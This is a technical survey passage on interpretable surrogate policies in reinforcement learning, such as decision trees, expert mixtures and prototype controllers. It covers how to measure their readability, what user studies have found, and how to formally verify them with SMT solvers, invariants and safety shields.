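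None of these language-model methods imitates a teacher, although the features of Ahmed and colleagues would make that easy. With the features fixed, the action is linear in W before the limits apply, so each round of a DAgger loop could fit W to the teacher's actions in one step by ordinary linear regression. Random search on return could then improve the result. If the regression fits poorly, the features are missing something the teacher uses, and the states with the largest errors would help the language model find it.

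## Checking whether a person can still read the policy

People accept a surrogate that earns less reward than its teacher because they can read it, but reading a policy can mean at least three things. Someone investigating an accident may want to simulate the policy by hand in one state. An auditor may want to understand everything the policy might do. An engineer may want to edit one part without breaking the rest. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (2019), which trains a tree directly from rewards, focuses on this last use and describes users who want to keep adjusting a policy after training.

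A richer surrogate can make a policy easier to understand as a whole but make each decision harder to work out by hand. The CartPole policy that Vasić and colleagues extracted is a single weighted sum of four variables, which is easier to grasp than a tree of depth 6 with up to 64 leaves. But each decision takes four multiplications, while the tree needs at most six comparisons and no arithmetic.

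Programs with memory can be short but still hard to simulate by hand. The parking controller of Inala and colleagues has a few short rules, but a reader has to know its current mode to predict its next move. The breadth-first search that FunSearch found is also short, but simulating it on a 100 × 100 grid could mean visiting thousands of cells. A programmer who recognizes the algorithm can predict without simulating it that the agent will take a shortest path.

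### The work behind one decision

Suppose the state has eight variables. The trees and the mixture below choose among four actions, and the nearest-prototype policy sets one continuous action with a linear rule in each region. The last column counts every threshold, coefficient, codeword coordinate and leaf value, plus the index of the variable that each axis-aligned test uses.

| Surrogate | Work for one decision | Numbers in the whole policy |
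|---|---|---|
| Hard tree, depth 6 | 6 comparisons | 190 |
| Hard mixture, 4 experts of depth 4 | 4 weighted sums, a choice of the largest, 4 comparisons | 220 |
| Nearest prototype, 32 regions | 32 distances, a choice of the smallest, 1 weighted sum | 544 |
| Full soft tree, depth 6 | 63 weighted sums, 63 sigmoids, 64 leaf weights, an average over the leaves | 823 |

If a person takes five seconds for every addition, multiplication, comparison and sigmoid, the hard tree takes half a minute, the mixture about six minutes, the prototype policy about 44 minutes, and the soft tree about two and a half hours. Most of the soft tree's time goes to visiting every node. A hard tree of the same depth with oblique splits needs only six weighted sums, which take less than nine minutes.

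The mixture and the hard tree are almost the same size here, so the mixture's extra work does not make the policy shorter. It does make the policy shorter when the alternative is a much larger tree. A tree with 1,024 leaves, the limit that Ringer and Tokic used, contains about 3,070 numbers. If that tree is balanced, a person can easily simulate one decision, which takes only ten comparisons, but the tree as a whole is very hard to grasp.

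Software can do some of this work by showing which part of the policy is active. The reader then has only four comparisons left to check in the mixture, or one weighted sum in the prototype policy. They can see what the active part does, but not why it is active. A soft tree that averages its leaves has no single active part to show, unless one leaf has nearly all the weight.

### Measuring readability without readers

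Studies with people are slow and expensive, so most papers report a proxy, usually the number of nodes. Kohler and colleagues object in their 2025 evaluation that this number doesn't show how difficult a single decision is to follow, because each decision uses only one path through the tree. They use two proxies based on a distinction by Zachary Lipton. The time a policy takes to choose one action stands for the effort of simulating a decision, and the size of its program in bytes stands for the effort of reading the whole policy.

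They compared linear policies, axis-aligned trees, oblique trees and small neural networks, all distilled from neural teachers. To make the measurements comparable, they rewrote each policy as plain Python that performs every operation in sequence, which they call unfolding. The linear policy for MountainCar, for example, becomes three weighted sums and two comparisons to find the largest. Without unfolding, policies of the same class got almost identical scores even when they had very different numbers of parameters.

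Trees did better than neural networks on time, but on size a neural network could do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. A small neural network had the best balance between return and readability on LunarLander, and a tree had the best balance on Pong, whichever proxy they used. No class they tried solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 state variables. Some fairly simple policies solved HalfCheetah, but solving it required a return of only 3,000, about a third of what Ringer and Tokic's teacher achieved.

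The number of state variables was the best predictor of how readable a good policy would be. Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict the proxies for readability, time and size, from properties of the task. The number of state variables accounted for 81% of the total importance in predicting time and 36% in predicting size.

Kohler and colleagues also criticize the use of verification time as a measure of interpretability. Bastani and colleagues had compared how long it took to verify trees and neural networks, but the two need different solvers, so some of the difference in time may come from the software. Kohler and colleagues therefore timed only neural networks, using one verifier and 500 random queries per task. Verification took longer for networks that scored worse on the study's interpretability proxies.

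Running time and program size are imperfect proxies for how easily a person can read a policy. A computer multiplies 20.64 by 0.037 about as quickly as it compares them, but a person finds the multiplication harder. Running time therefore probably understates how much harder oblique tests and linear rules are for a person to simulate. Program size can also mislead, since replacing "s[2]" with "pole_angle" makes the program longer but easier to read.

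Kohler and colleagues support their proxies by showing that the proxies agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. They did not test the proxies on readers. They say their method should extend to combinations of trees, linear policies and networks, which would include hard mixtures and linear model trees. Programs with loops need more work, because the length of the unfolded program can change from step to step. The evaluation also leaves out sparsity, which is the main reason ICCT's leaf rules are short.

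### Fewer inputs in each soft test

A soft tree is easier to read if each node relies on a few variables. Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, adds a penalty that encourages this during training. For a node with weights w₁ to w_d, the measure of how many inputs it uses is

share of input j = |w_j| / (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

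effective inputs = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

A node that weights all d of its inputs equally has d effective inputs, and a node that uses only one has 1. Weights of 8, 1 and 1 give shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The squares of these shares sum to 0.66, so the node has 1/0.66 = 1.52 effective inputs. The penalty falls as the sum of squared shares rises. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the penalty, so the node can stay sharp while it concentrates on fewer variables.

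Yang tested the penalty on two classification datasets, with five seeds each, and compared it with the usual penalties on the absolute weights (L1) and the squared weights (L2).

| Dataset | Penalty | Effective inputs per node | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, 13 inputs | none | 8.94 | 100.0% |
| Wine | L1 | 5.23 | 100.0% |
| Wine | L2 | 8.49 | 100.0% |
| Wine | Yang's | 1.54 | 93.9% |
| Digits, 64 inputs | none | 45.28 | 92.3% |
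| Digits | L1 | 30.13 | 94.9% |
| Digits | L2 | 43.25 | 96.0% |
| Digits | Yang's | 9.06 | 94.6% |

The loss of accuracy on Wine is only about two of the 36 test wines. On Digits, the new penalty does better than using no penalty, but so do L1 and L2, which are slightly more accurate than the new penalty. Yang set the new penalty's strength to 5 on Wine and 0.1 on Digits, but kept L1 and L2 at 0.1 on both. A stronger L1 penalty might have reduced the number of effective inputs further.

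The average also hides some unreadable nodes. On Digits, the largest weight in a node has an average share of 0.695. A node with that share can have at most 1/0.695² = 2.07 effective inputs, but the average number of effective inputs is 9.06, so some nodes still depend on many pixels.

A reader also can't safely ignore the small weights. In the test 0.8x + 0.1y + 0.1z > 0.5, with all three inputs between 0 and 1, y and z can change the answer whenever x is between 0.375 and 0.625, even though the test has only 1.52 effective inputs. The tree also still averages its leaves, so the reader has to work through every node as before.

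For control, Yang trained soft trees with PPO, without a teacher. Adding the penalty reduced effective inputs from 2.94 to 1.62 on CartPole and from 9.46 to 1.96 on MiniPacman, a small maze game with 14 inputs. The trees succeeded in every evaluation episode with or without the penalty. However, Yang ran only two seeds per task, and the figures come from one of them. Yang did not test the trees on human readers.

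### Pruning a distilled tree

Another way to make a policy easier to grasp is to fit a large tree and cut it down. Ringer and Tokic do this with a method that uses the policy's own behavior to decide what to cut:

1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes, and merge neighboring leaves that have the same action.
3. Run the smaller tree. Accept the cut if the return has not fallen too far in this step and is still above a fixed minimum.
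4. If the cut fails, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
5. Repeat until no further cut passes, keeping a record of every accepted change.

On continuous LunarLander, return did not fall steadily as the tree shrank.

| Leaves | Return | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 ± 96 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219 ± 126 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 164 ± 150 | 62.1% |
| 121 | 137 ± 158 | 51.9% |
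| 33 | 194 ± 119 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206 ± 91 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168 ± 157 | 63.9% |
| 29 | 185 ± 131 | 70.4% |

If pruning had to keep 60% of the teacher's return at every step, it would have stopped before reaching 121 leaves and missed the much better tree with 32. Further pruning can improve a tree by replacing a bad branch with a single action that works better. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning sometimes removes branches that overfitted the training data.

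Chance also affects these scores. If each mean comes from 100 episodes, its standard error is between 9 and 16 points. In that case, the 70-point difference between 121 and 32 leaves is probably real, but some of the 38-point difference between 32 and 31 could be luck, especially as 32 stands out among many sizes. It makes sense to save the tree at every size and choose the smallest that still does well on new episodes.

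Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that the number of leaves is only a proxy for readability, because a larger tree with clear variables may be easier to understand than a smaller one with obscure variables. They call for user studies to find out which measures match human understanding.

### How far an edit reaches

Pruning edits a policy automatically and tests it after each edit. A person who edits a policy by hand needs to run the same kind of test and to know which states the edit affects. In a hard tree, changing a leaf changes the action only in the states that reach that leaf, so edits like the corrected paddle test in Pong are fairly easy to check.

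Richer surrogates vary in how local an edit is. Changing a leaf in one expert of a hard mixture is as local as changing a leaf in a single tree, but changing the gate is not. If an engineer adds 0.2 to one expert's gate score to fix the policy's behavior in one place, that expert takes over every other state where it trailed the top-scoring expert by less than 0.2. Moving a codeword in a prototype policy shifts its borders with all neighboring codewords.

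In a soft tree, every leaf contributes to every action. Suppose an engineer raises one leaf's probability of pushing left from 0.1 to 0.9. In a distant state where that leaf has a weight of 0.1, the policy's probability of pushing left rises by 0.08, which is enough to change the action if that probability was 0.45. Correcting a shared subroutine in a modular program also affects every part that uses it, which can fix several parts at once but break one that relied on the old behavior.

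An engineer can check an edit by running the old and new policies on the same recorded states and listing the states where the action changes. If the list includes states the engineer didn't mean to affect, the edit is too broad. The engineer then has to run the edited policy, because even a local change leads the system into different states later.

As with local controllers, average return can hide rare failures after editing or pruning, because a rarely visited node may handle an emergency. Starting some test episodes in known emergencies helps test these nodes properly.

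### Asking a computer for the explanation

When a policy is too large for a person to read, a program can still answer some questions about it. For example, it can look for a sufficient reason, which is a set of variables whose values guarantee the chosen action whatever the values of the others. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines how hard such questions are to answer for ensembles, which are collections of models that vote on the output.

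In the table, "fast" means computing time grows only polynomially with model size. "Hard" means no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Shapley values divide the credit for a decision among the variables.

| Question about one decision | One tree | One linear model | Many trees | A small, fixed number of trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these variables guarantee it? | fast | fast | hard | fast |
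| What is the fewest variables that could change it? | fast | fast | hard | fast |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | hard | fast | hard | hard |
| How often do these variables preserve it? | fast | hard | hard | fast |
| What are the Shapley values? | fast | hard | hard | fast |

A majority vote among many small trees is hard to explain because it can encode a difficult logical formula. For example, suppose a formula is true when at least one of its n clauses is true. We can encode it with one small tree for each clause and n − 1 trees that always vote yes, so the majority votes yes exactly when the formula is true. Checking whether the vote is always yes therefore means checking whether the formula is always true, which is a well-known hard problem.

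For k trees with m leaves each, the algorithms take time that grows roughly as m^k. With 64 leaves in total, there are 1,024 combinations of leaves for two trees of 32 leaves, 65,536 for four trees of 16, and about 4.3 billion for 16 trees of four. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones.

These results apply directly to surrogates that combine trees by voting with fixed weights, such as an ordinary forest. They don't cover MoËT, whose gate gives the experts different weights in different states, or policies that choose a local controller by distance. However, a two-action gate with depth-0 experts, like the CartPole policy of Vasić and colleagues, is a single linear model. Finding the smallest set of variables that guarantees an action is fast for this policy but hard for a tree, so the richer surrogate is easier to explain in that way.

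Bassan and colleagues also prove that just two linear models can make most of these questions hard, but their proofs use yes-or-no inputs. They say the results carry over to continuous inputs, which seems too strong a claim for the question in the table's first row. With two linear models and a range of values for each variable, a computer can answer that question quickly by solving one or two linear programs.

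The same approach works for a hard mixture with continuous inputs. For each leaf with a different action, a small linear program checks whether some state can reach that leaf while its expert has the highest score. Four experts of depth 4 have 64 leaves, so this takes at most 64 programs.

Bassan and colleagues distinguish their computational measure from human understanding. A person may not understand an answer that a computer produces quickly. For example, a computer might find that six of eight variables guarantee an action, and the reader could still have no idea why.

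### Studies with human readers

The few studies with people mostly test hard trees. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) had 231 online participants predict an agent's decisions from a tree, a program or one of two text descriptions. On average, people who saw the tree predicted over one more decision correctly than those who saw either text, but they preferred using text. They rated the program as harder to use than the tree or either text.

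However, the result depended on experience. Participants with little background in computer science correctly predicted about two more decisions with one of the text versions than with the tree. It makes sense to test a policy on the people who will use it, because an operator and a programmer may need different versions.

The most relevant evidence on richer surrogates is a study of ICCT by Paleja and colleagues. The 34 participants rated ICCT easier to simulate, quicker to validate and more interpretable than a neural network. But a neural network is a weak baseline for readability, and the study doesn't show how much readability ICCT gives up compared with a plain tree, which someone choosing between the two would need to know. Paleja and colleagues also describe soft trees as not interpretable before hardening, but that is their judgment, not a study finding.

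In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva and colleagues gave 15 people a hardened tree, a hardened rule list and a simple network for CartPole, and timed them as they predicted actions in five states. This tests how well people can simulate single decisions on a very easy task. For their 2024 paper, Kohler and colleagues asked 19 AI experts which of four Pong policies was the most interpretable, but told them they did not have to read the policies carefully. The answers are first impressions and may be weak evidence of whether the experts could use the policies.

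Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, ran a larger study with 50 people, who had to work out the action of a distilled tree in four states of the game Ms. Pac-Man. They also measured response times and trust, but did not compare the tree with any other surrogate. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree printed for these questions in the paper starts by testing feature 13. No one could answer the questions from that tree, so the participants may have seen a different one.

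The features also have no names, because a neural network computes them from the screen. A reader can check that feature 13 is above 0.81 and follow the correct branch without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this loss of meaning. They also cut their printed trees to a depth of three, while the returns they report come from the full trees. A readability test should use the same tree that produced the reported return.

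No one seems to have tested whether people can read a mixture of expert trees, an unhardened soft tree, a nearest-prototype policy or a learned state machine for control. Claims that these surrogates are readable rest on proxies and on their builders' judgment.

A useful study would distill several surrogates from the same teacher and give each to a separate group of people. Participants would predict single actions, say whether the policy could ever take a certain action in a certain situation, and make a requested edit without changing anything else. Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% correct answers would take about 290 answers per surrogate for each kind of question. If each person answered four questions of each kind, each group would need somewhat more than 73 people, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

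## Verifying the richer surrogate in closed loop

Closed-loop verification covers every situation a controller might face, including states that no test run has visited, while even a careful reader can check only some of them. The user supplies a set of allowed starting states, a definition of the unsafe states, and equations for how the system responds to each action. The proof has to show that the system, when run by the controller, never reaches an unsafe state from any allowed starting state.

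To get such a proof from an SMT solver, one usually has it search for a counterexample, which is a run that starts in an allowed state, follows the controller and the equations, and reaches an unsafe state. If the solver proves that no such run exists, the controller is safe under those equations.

### A solver query for CartPole

Bastani and colleagues designed a query of this kind for a single tree, and Vasić and colleagues reused it for their hard mixtures. It checks whether the pole stays within a set angle during the first ten steps. Let x and v be the cart's position and velocity, p and q the pole's angle and angular velocity, and s the vector of all four. For a mixture of two depth-2 trees, the query has five parts.

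1. Starting states: x, v, p and q all lie between −0.05 and 0.05.
2. Gate: if θ₁ · s > θ₂ · s, the first expert acts. Otherwise the second one does.
3. Trees: each expert becomes a nested "if". For example, one depth-2 tree that Vasić and colleagues print becomes "if q < −0.033, then (if p < 0.039, left, else right), else (if p < −0.037, left, else right)".
4. Dynamics: linear equations give the next state. With a = 1 for a push to the right and a = −1 for a push to the left, the standard simulator's constants give

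   next p = p + 0.020q

   next q = q + 0.316p − 0.293a

   and two similar equations for the cart.
5. Negated property: at one of the ten steps, the pole's angle is beyond the limit.

The query contains a copy of parts 2 to 4 for each step and requires everything to hold at once. If the solver finds values that satisfy the query, they describe a starting state from which the controller fails. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the pole stays within the limit for ten steps.

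Part 2 can compare linear scores instead of softmax weights because the weights share a denominator and the exponential function is increasing. The query therefore needs no exponentials, which SMT solvers cannot handle efficiently.

The shortcut fails for a soft gate, where the action depends on how large the weights are and not only on which is largest. In a given state, let d_j be the probability that expert j assigns to "left" minus the probability it assigns to "right". The soft mixture prefers left when

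exp(θ₁ · s) d₁ + … + exp(θ_E · s) d_E > 0

With two experts, this can still be made linear. If d₁ = 0.6 and d₂ = −0.8, the mixture outputs left when exp(θ₁ · s − θ₂ · s) > 0.8/0.6, or θ₁ · s − θ₂ · s > 0.29. Each pair of leaves needs its own threshold, but the solver's constraints contain no exponentials. With three or more experts, dividing by one exponential generally leaves at least two others, and taking the logarithm no longer removes them.

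### A billion sequences in a few seconds

Vasić and colleagues ran the query on hard mixtures of different sizes, and all of them passed. On a laptop processor, verification took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two experts and up to 336 seconds with eight. The number of experts affected the time more than tree depth did. Bastani and colleagues verified a single tree in 1.5 seconds, though on a different machine.

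Verification time probably grows because there are more cases to check. Two experts with four leaves each give eight choices at every step, so there are up to 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, sequences of choices over ten steps. Eight experts of the same size give up to 32¹⁰, about a million times as many.

A solver can rule out most of these sequences without checking each one individually. If the first push is to the right, the pole's angular velocity afterwards is between −0.36 and −0.23 for any allowed starting state. The top test of the printed tree, q < −0.033, must then be true at the second step, so two of the tree's four leaves cannot be reached. The solver can therefore eliminate every sequence that starts with a push to the right and then uses either of those leaves. The gate allows fewer such shortcuts because each comparison between experts involves all four variables. This may be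 why extra experts add more time than extra depth.

### What ten steps leave open

In the standard simulator, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the ten-step proof covers 0.2 seconds, or 5% of a 200-step episode. A bad controller can pass such a check. For example, a controller that alternates left and right pushes and ignores the pole would pass with a limit of 12°, the angle at which CartPole episodes end, because under the linear equations the pole leans at most about 6° after ten steps. From the worst starting state, however, the pole exceeds 12° at step 20.

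The proof also covers only a small box of starting states, and it doesn't rule out the cart leaving the track. The linear equations are accurate near the upright position but not exact, so the result strictly applies to a slightly different system. One can fix this by bounding the error of the linear equations and letting the solver add any error within that bound at each step. Bastani and colleagues suggest something similar, using upper and lower bounds on the true equations.

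Verification can cover unlimited time if the system keeps returning to the same set of states. Bastani and colleagues used this idea for a simplified version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. They asked whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, the longest the trip can take at the lowest allowed speed. If so, the same argument applies after each return, and the controller never misses the ball.

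The tree had 31 nodes and had earned the maximum return in all 50 test episodes. The SMT solver Z3 still found that it could lose when the ball was near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added a test at the top of the tree to take a safer action in that region, and the proof then succeeded. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. Each check took under five seconds.

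### Linear rules and the borders between them

Local controllers with linear rules suit the same kind of query. If the system's equations are next s = As + Ba and the rule in region i is a = K_i s + k_i, then within that region

next s = (A + BK_i)s + Bk_i

which is again linear. Limits on the action add cases, because the rule's output can be below the lower limit, between the limits or above the upper one. A policy with 32 regions and one action therefore has up to 96 cases per step.

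How hard the borders are to encode depends on how the policy measures distance. With Euclidean distance, the squares of the state variables cancel when we compare two codewords c₁ and c₂, and the state belongs to c₁ when

2(c₂ − c₁) · s < |c₂|² − |c₁|²

Every border is flat, and the policy has the same form as a hard gate with linear scores.

Deproost and colleagues used Manhattan distance, which bends the borders. Two of the codewords in their SimpleGoal policy are (0.583, 0.303) and (0.826, 0.460). The Euclidean border between them would be the line 0.486x + 0.314y = 0.462. The Manhattan border has three pieces:

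- a vertical line at x = 0.783, where y is below 0.303
- the diagonal x + y = 1.086, where y is between 0.303 and 0.460
- a vertical line at x = 0.626, where y is above 0.460

A solver can still handle this with linear arithmetic, but each variable now has three ranges: below both codewords, between them and above both. With 17 variables, this gives up to 3¹⁷, or about 129 million, combinations for a single pair of codewords. If the two codewords differ by the same amount in both variables, whole areas can be equally close to both, and the proof has to use the same tie-breaking rule as the controller. Anyone who plans to verify a prototype policy should therefore fit it with Euclidean distance from the start.

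*Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) searches for the safest sequence in which to use a family of linear controllers, and it reduces the number of sequences to check by discarding those that share a bad beginning. Each step scores at most 1, which means it is certain to be safe. Suppose the best sequence found so far has lost 1.5 points in total, and another has already lost 1.8 after ten steps. Later steps can't recover lost points, so the search drops every sequence that begins with the same ten choices. It typically has to check fewer than 2,000 sequences. This method picks one good sequence, but verifying a policy with a fixed gate means covering every sequence the gate can produce.

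Near a goal state, it may be enough to study one rule. Bastani and colleagues did this for a three-node tree with linear rules in its leaves. They trained the tree to imitate a classical optimal controller because neither their network nor the tree distilled from it was stable. They then searched for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that is zero at the goal and falls along every path toward it. They found one in 3.9 seconds, which proved that the system settles from any state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of the goal. A brute-force check had covered only a tiny fraction of this region after ten minutes.

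The method, as described, computes the states from which one leaf's rule is stable and keeps those that lie inside the leaf. This doesn't guarantee stability, because a path that starts inside the leaf can still leave it on the way to the goal, and another rule then takes over. Shrinking the region until a whole level set of the energy function fits inside the leaf would fix this, since the energy can't rise and the path therefore can't get out.

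### Joining regions with invariants

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem of paths that cross borders by choosing the regions and proving them safe at the same time. Each linear rule gets an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves while that rule is in control. They describe the set with a polynomial E that meets three conditions:

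- E(s) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- E(s) ≤ 0 in every starting state that the rule has to handle.
- E(next s) ≤ E(s) whenever the rule acts.

If E starts at or below zero, it stays there, so the system can't reach an unsafe state. The procedure distils a neural teacher.

1. Pick a starting state that no invariant covers yet.
2. Fit a linear rule by random search, so that it imitates the teacher on the rule's own runs. Unsafe states carry a large penalty.
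3. Search for a polynomial E that meets the three conditions.
4. If the search fails, halve the size of the box of starting states around the chosen state and return to step 2. If it succeeds, keep the rule and its invariant.
5. Repeat until the invariants together cover all the starting states.

The finished program uses the first rule in the list whose invariant contains the current state. That rule keeps the next state in the same invariant. If the next state is also in an earlier rule's invariant, the earlier rule takes over and is safe there. The program therefore never leaves the union of the invariants.

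Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with an oscillator that can start anywhere with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. They needed two rules, 0.39x − 1.41y and 0.88x − 2.34y. Neither rule's invariant covers all the starting states, because the corner (−2.5, −2) is only in the first invariant and (2.5, 2) is only in the second.

The teacher was useful even for very simple rules. In a version of the pendulum task with a tight limit on the action, neither reinforcement learning nor random search found a safe linear rule directly, but imitating the network quickly produced one.

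The method makes programs harder to read. The borders are now polynomials, and each of the three conditions in the program for one pendulum task has 13 coefficients. The method also needs more computation as the number of variables grows. A polynomial of degree 4 has up to 15 terms with two variables and up to 4,845 with 16. For a line of eight cars, which has 16 variables, verification took 173 seconds at degree 2 and 540 seconds at degree 4. At degree 8, with up to 735,471 terms, the search didn't finish within two hours. A degree that is too low can also fail. On the pendulum, the search found no invariant of degree 2 within two hours. The procedure may never end, since it can keep halving the boxes, but in the experiments it found a verified program for all 15 systems.

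### Sigmoids and blended trees

A soft tree that averages its leaves has a sigmoid at every node, and sigmoids contain exponentials. Taking the more probable branch at each node avoids them. Since σ(z) > 0.5 exactly when z > 0, the result is an ordinary tree with oblique splits, which a solver can encode exactly. But this is a different policy from the averaged tree, and like any hardened tree, it may get less reward.

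The alternative is to keep the sigmoids and bound them. Suppose a node's weighted sum lies between 1 and 2 over some set of states. Its probability is then between 0.73 and 0.88, and if it blends actions of +1 and −1, the resulting action is between 0.46 and 0.76. If the weighted sum ranges from −2 to 2, the action could be anywhere from −0.76 to 0.76, which may be too wide a range to prove anything. Splitting the set into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but adds cases to check.

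*Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (Wang and Zhu, 2023) uses a more precise kind of bound, a polynomial plus an interval that contains the remaining error. Its controllers are if–else programs with linear rules, trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher. During verification, a sigmoid blends the two branches of every "if", as in a soft tree. For each time interval, the analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could be in, including states between control steps.

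Such sets tend to grow, because each one has to contain all the error in the one before. In Wang and Zhu's example, an oscillator has to avoid an obstacle and reach a small target within 120 steps. The program did so in extensive simulations, but the computed sets kept expanding and the analysis couldn't confirm that it always reaches the target. When a proof fails like this, there may be no real counterexample to train on.

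Their tool, VEL, trains on the computed sets instead. It measures how far the sets violate the requirements, for example by missing the target, and adjusts the program's parameters by gradient descent until the violation is zero. This favors controllers that are easy to verify as well as safe. If a controller shrinks the set to 0.9 times its width at each step and the analysis adds an error of 0.01, the width approaches 0.1. If the controller instead stretches the set by a factor of 1.1, the width grows without limit, even if every real path reaches the target.

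This loop needs a verifier fast enough to run repeatedly. Wang and Zhu report that two leading tools for neural controllers each took over 100 seconds to analyze a simple two-layer network on the oscillator. They also find that training on verification results has substantial benefits.

The proof applies to the blended program, so that is the version to deploy. The printed oscillator program, which predates this training, shows how much the hardened version can differ. The hardened version applies one rule if 28.33x₁ + 4.23x₂ + 4.16 ≥ 0 and another otherwise. At (−0.05, 0), on the edge of the target, the first rule gives an action of 0.01 and the second gives 8.16. The sigmoid gives the first rule a weight of 0.94, so the blended action is 0.50, while the hardened version would output 0.01.

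Soft mixtures of trees and voting forests are harder to verify than hard mixtures because every tree affects every action. A hard mixture of eight trees with four leaves each has 32 cases per step. If all eight trees contribute, each combination of leaves is a separate case, which gives 4⁸ = 65,536. The hardness results of Bassan and colleagues also apply here, since checking whether a forest could ever push left in a certain region is the same kind of problem as checking whether certain variables guarantee a push to the right.

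Vasić and colleagues say they might extend their proofs to soft mixtures by building on Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's work on verifying random forests and other tree ensembles, but they leave this to future work. Until someone does it, a mixture that needs a proof should have a hard gate or very few experts.

### Contracts between modules

A program with memory needs extra variables in the query, such as the current mode of a state machine or the accumulated error of a PID controller. Unrolling the program step by step soon becomes impractical if it can switch modes many times. It is often easier to verify each module separately and then check that the modules fit together.

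To verify a modular program, one writes a contract for each module, listing the states in which it may start, what it guarantees while it runs, and the states in which it may hand over control. The proof must show that each module keeps its contract and that the next module may start in any state where the previous one hands over.

The simplified parking example, in which the front and rear gaps add up to 1.0 and each step moves the car by 0.1, needs two contracts:

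- Forward mode starts with a front gap between 0.31 and 0.77. It moves only if the gap is above 0.31, so the gap never falls below 0.21. It hands over with a front gap between 0.21 and 0.31, and therefore a rear gap between 0.69 and 0.79.
- Reverse mode starts with a rear gap between 0.33 and 0.79. It moves only if the gap is above 0.33, so the gap never falls below 0.23. It hands over with a rear gap between 0.23 and 0.33, and therefore a front gap between 0.67 and 0.77.

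Each hand-over falls within the range that the other mode accepts. The car therefore never touches its neighbors, however many passes it makes, and the proof needs only one short argument per mode.

Contracts also limit how much work an edit creates. If an engineer changes reverse mode and it still satisfies its contract, the proof for forward mode still holds. Contracts can also show how an edit weakens a guarantee. When Inala and colleagues reduced both gap thresholds to 0.1, the car did better, but in this simplified example the guaranteed gap would shrink almost to zero. The real task is harder to verify because the contracts must also cover the car's angle and sideways position. The contracts above prove only that the car doesn't hit anything. Proving that it gets out would also require showing that each pair of passes brings it closer to the exit by some minimum amount.

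When the modules are neural networks, as in SkillTree, proving that each one meets its contract is as hard as proving any other property of a neural controller. The readable tree that chooses between the skills makes it easier to check when the controller switches from one to another, but it doesn't make the skills themselves easier to check.

### Proofs about the program alone

Proving that a program's actions obey certain rules is much easier than proving what those actions do to the system. Siboni and colleagues used Z3 to prove that all 174 of the steel-rolling programs they audited obey three such rules. The programs never roll the steel thinner than the target, never exceed the reduction allowed in one pass, and never ask for a negative reduction. The audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

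None of these rules requires the program to reach the target thickness. In one test, the highest-scoring program had to roll a slab from 100 mm to 2 mm. At 5.400015 mm, it could remove up to 3.4 mm in the next pass. The remaining 3.400015 mm was just over this limit, so the program skipped its finishing rule and chose a pass of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores passes below 1 mm, so the thickness stayed the same and the program repeated this choice until the episode ended. Siboni and colleagues note that one more rule would have caught this by requiring the program to remove at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and a 1 mm pass is allowed.

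The translation from program to formula can also be wrong. An earlier version of their translator kept outdated values for code it couldn't translate, which led to invalid proofs of a further property for 63 programs. It makes sense to test any translation by running the original program on random states and checking that the formula gives the same actions.

### What the proof covers

A proof that the surrogate is safe may not hold for its neural teacher, because the teacher may act differently in some states. Suppose their actions never differ by more than ε in the region that matters. The teacher then behaves like the surrogate with a disturbance w added to its action, where |w| ≤ ε. If the surrogate stays safe under every such disturbance, the teacher is safe too.

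For example, suppose the next state is 1.1s + a and the surrogate chooses a = −0.6s. With a disturbance w of size at most ε, the next state is 0.5s + w, so a state between −1 and 1 stays in that range if ε is at most 0.5. If the surrogate instead chooses a = −0.15s, the next state is 0.95s + w, and ε can be at most 0.05. A proof with a larger margin can cover a teacher that the surrogate copies less closely.

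*Verification in the Loop* (2021) uses this approach for neural controllers, replacing the network with polynomials and treating the approximation error as an outside disturbance.

The bound must hold in every state of the region, so a small average error on test states isn't enough. Such a bound rarely helps with discrete actions, because two policies that disagree differ by a whole action. In the CartPole equations, pushing left instead of right changes the pole's next angular velocity by 0.59. Even with 99.9% fidelity, the wrong push could still drop the pole in one of the remaining 0.1% of states. To extend the proof, one has to show that the policies agree in every state of the region, or that either action is safe wherever they might disagree. Both require analyzing the network itself, but only for one decision at a time.

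If no such bound is available, one can deploy the surrogate in place of the teacher and accept its lower return. Zhu and colleagues instead use it as a safeguard they call a shield. At each step, the shield predicts the next state under the network's action. If that state is inside the combined invariant, the shield allows the action; otherwise, the surrogate acts. This keeps the system inside the invariant whatever the network does.

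Each system ran 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. The table shows five of the eight systems in which the network alone broke the safety rule. Settling time is the average number of steps before the system becomes steady, so lower is better.

| System | State variables | Linear rules | Failures, network alone | Shield interventions | Settling time, network with shield | Settling time, surrogate alone |
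|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | 60 | 65 | 44 | 59 |
| CartPole | 4 | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 1 | 61 | 236 | 146 | 514 |
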